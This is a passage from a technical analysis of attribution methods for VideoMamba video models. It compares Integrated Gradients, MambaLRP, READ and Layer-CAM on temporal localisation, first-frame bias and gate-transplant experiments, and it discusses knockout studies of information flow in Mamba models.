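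Each block scans the sequence in both directions. In the forward scan, the class token comes before all the frames, so it receives no information from them. In the backward scan, the model processes the frames from last to first and then reaches the class token. The start of the video is therefore closest to the readout, and the end is farthest from it.

The difference in decay can be large. For a coordinate with A = −1 and a step size of 0.001 for every token, an average token from the first frame of a 16-frame clip retains 91% of its written value at the readout, while one from the last frame retains 5%. With a step size of 0.01, the first frame's token retains 38% and the last frame's retains almost nothing. These figures describe one scan in one block. Over several blocks, the first frame's tokens can also pick up information from later frames and pass it on.

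In October 2026, Trędowicz and colleagues tested their own method, READ, against IG, MambaLRP and Layer-CAM, which combines a layer's activations with their gradients. They used released VideoMamba models in tiny, small and medium sizes. The videos came from COIN (instructional videos covering 180 tasks), Kinetics-400 (human actions) and Something-Something v2 (people handling objects).

They ran IG with 16 steps and don't seem to state the baseline. Sixteen steps may be too few for a scan this long. If 6,000 later tokens each change their decay by 0.01 between baseline and input, the cumulative decay changes by 3.75 with each IG step. A right-endpoint sum would then recover only 9% of the most distant token's exact score, and a midpoint sum would recover 59%.

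### Chance-level localisation and a positive flipping score

COIN records when each step of a task happens, for example when someone pulls the cork from a bottle. Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether the frame with the highest score fell inside the annotated step, and how much of the positive attribution did. They used 300 clips for this and about 690 for a temporal flipping score, which ranks whole frames. The ranges in the table cover the three model sizes:

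| Measure on COIN | Random | IG | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring frame inside the step | 44–52% | 46–49% | 47–50% | 53–59% |
| Positive attribution inside the step | 50% | 50% | 55–57% | about 60% |
| Temporal flipping score (small model) | −0.018 | 0.138 | 0.253 | 0.298 |

The flipping score here uses the class probability instead of the logit. Trędowicz and colleagues measure the area under the probability curve as they restore the best-ranked frames to a blank clip, then subtract the area under the curve as they delete those frames from the full clip. Restoring the best-ranked frames first is equivalent to removing the least relevant frames first. Random rankings score slightly below zero, probably because the test stops at 14/16 of the frames, so clips have slightly fewer real frames on average in the restoring test than in the deletion test.

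IG is at chance on both measures of where the action happens, but clearly above chance at predicting which frames affect the output. These results are compatible because the model can recognise a task from frames outside the annotated step. Suppose eight frames show a champagne bottle, four inside the step and four outside, and the model relies on all eight equally. A method that ranked these eight first, in random order, would score very well on flipping, but its top frame would lie inside the step only half the time.

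This can't be the whole explanation, because MambaLRP and READ put more than half of their positive attribution inside the step for the same models, so the useful frames seem to lie there somewhat more often. IG's ranking is probably noisier. The flipping test uses the whole ranking, so a weak tendency to rank useful frames higher adds up, whereas the position of the highest score depends on a single frame. That position is also an insensitive measure, since MambaLRP is close to chance on it despite its much better flipping score.

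Frames that mislead the model could also contribute. On COIN, keeping only the frames that READ or MambaLRP ranked highest sometimes gave better accuracy than using the full clip. A method can score better on the flipping test by ranking misleading frames last, even if it orders the others almost at random.

The positive flipping score doesn't show that IG finds evidence far from the readout, because a method could get a positive score by correctly ordering only the frames near the beginning of the video. Separate flipping scores for the first and second halves of each clip would be more informative.

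### The bias towards the first frame

If scores favour positions near the readout, the highest score should fall on the first frame too often. The table shows how often it does, again as a range over the three model sizes and with 300 clips for each model and dataset:

| Dataset | Chance | Layer-CAM | IG | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 6.2% | 29–89% | 11–18% | 23–36% | 3–8% |
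| Kinetics-400 | 6.2% | 37–87% | 15–26% | 44–67% | 12–28% |
| COIN | 3.1% | 16–72% | 9–12% | 7–13% | 1–4% |

IG exceeds chance by a factor of roughly two to four in all nine combinations of dataset and model. Its bias is smaller than MambaLRP's on the first two datasets, but noise could partly explain this, since a purely random ranking has no bias.

On COIN, this bias is enough to explain how often IG's highest-scoring frame falls inside the annotated step. A control map that scored all frames equally peaked inside the step in only 7% of clips, presumably because ties go to the first frame. If the first frame lies inside the step that rarely, a method that chose it as often as IG does, and otherwise chose at random, would land inside the step in 46% to 47% of clips. IG did so in 46% to 49%.

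The first frame decays least, so the model may really depend on it more than on the others, and the bias isn't necessarily an error. To isolate the effect of position, Trędowicz and colleagues tested MambaLRP and READ on 40 clips of pure noise. On the Something-Something model, the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the video was −0.72 for MambaLRP and +0.07 for READ. On the Kinetics model, it was −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ. MambaLRP's scores therefore follow the scan order even without content, although this could also reflect how the model itself responds to noise.

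READ reduces the bias partly by design. It divides each frame's score by the square root of an estimate of how much could reach the readout from that frame, regardless of its content. It also weights each block's contributions by the logit's gradient, averaged as the block's output goes from absent to fully added. This average is a small path integral, much like IG's. When Trędowicz and colleagues used only the gradient at the final state, the correlation on noise for the Something-Something model went from +0.07 to −0.30. So the bias depends on both the decay and how a method translates the state into the logit.

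MambaLRP had a higher temporal flipping score than READ on Something-Something v2 for all three model sizes, and on the other two datasets for the tiny model. It also ranked patches within frames better than READ. IG found relevant regions within frames to some extent. On Something-Something v2, 64% to 67% of its positive attribution lay inside the boxes around hands and objects, compared with 49% for random scores. The pattern was the reverse in the synthetic time series, where methods found the right steps but not the right features.

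### Transplanting the gates

The same study tested which parts of a block determine the prediction. The program ran one clip, the recipient, through the model, but replaced some of its gates or coefficients in every block with those from another clip, the donor. If the replaced part carries the class, the model should predict the donor's class. The table gives results for 40 pairs of clips from Something-Something v2 before the slash and 40 from Kinetics-400 after it:

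| Taken from the donor | Prediction matches the donor's | Correlation with donor's logits | Correlation with recipient's logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative gate | 88% / 92% | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| Step size, B_t and C_t | 2% / 0% | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| Step size | 2% / 0% | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| B_t and C_t | 0% / 0% | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| Nothing | 2% / 2% | 0.10 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

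Transplanting the multiplicative gate, which acts on the scan's output, almost always makes the model predict the donor's class. Transplanting the step size and the B_t and C_t projections almost never does, but these coefficients still affect the prediction. Using the donor's step sizes lowers the correlation with the recipient's own logits from 1.00 to about 0.36.

The credit IG gives a step size may therefore reflect a real effect on the output, even though step sizes carry little information about which class is correct. MambaLRP and READ both hold the step sizes constant, so their scores omit that effect.

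The result doesn't show that the scan is unnecessary. Each block computes the multiplicative gate from vectors that contain the output of earlier blocks, including whatever their scans collected from the video. Transplanting the gates in all the blocks therefore transfers much of the information the donor's scans collected. Transplanting the gates one block at a time would show where the class information first enters them. Trędowicz and colleagues present the test as a check on their method's assumptions, not as a general claim about Mamba.

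### Forgotten or missed

A distant input can have a low score because the model has lost the information from it, or because the attribution method has missed information the model retained. In the planted-block data, accuracy distinguishes these two cases, since no model can identify the class without the block. Real data contain other clues, so good accuracy doesn't prove that a model used a particular early input.

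The direct test on real data is to replace the early input with a plausible alternative and see whether the output changes. If the output changes but the input's attribution score is low, either the method has missed the input or the baseline is similar to the input there. If the output doesn't change, the model may have forgotten the input, or it may get the same information from elsewhere. Replacing all the sources of that information together tests for this redundancy.

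Knockout experiments show which route information takes through a model. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used 672 statements, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the compared models completed correctly. They set to zero the hidden-attention entries that link the subject's tokens to the last token, in nine consecutive layers at a time. The probability of the correct answer fell markedly when those layers were somewhat past the middle of the network. So the models had kept information from the subject and were using it at the last position. An attribution method that gave the subject a score near zero in such a case would be wrong.

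Endy and colleagues also connected this to state decay. They ranked each layer's channels by the decay rates in their learned weights. Knocking out only the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as knocking out all the channels, while knocking out the fastest third had little or no effect. So a test of whether the model has lost a token should measure cumulative decay in the slow channels. An average over all channels could make a token seem lost when the slow channels still hold it. Even if every channel in one layer has lost the token, information about it may still reach the readout through other layers.

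The knockout removes what a token added to the state but not the token's influence on the step sizes, and Endy and colleagues note that it can't test gates or convolutions. It can also put the network into unnatural states. When they blocked the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of a Mamba model, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1 no matter how low it had been before, and they don't explain why. Their prompts are also short, so the results don't show how much information survives over thousands of tokens.

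For longer texts, removing the tokens in between is a useful intervention because it also removes the decay they cause. In *LAMB*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) filter out less important tokens while the model runs, without retraining it, and report average gains of up to 30% over the best earlier methods on long-context benchmarks. If a model answers correctly only after this filtering, the early information had probably decayed too far in the full text, so a low attribution score for it there would be correct.

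Reversing the frame order in VideoMamba would help explain why IG scores the first frame highest. If the first position still gets the highest score when a different frame occupies it, the high score comes from the scan order. Replacing the frame at that position would then show whether the model's prediction depends on it as strongly as the score suggests.
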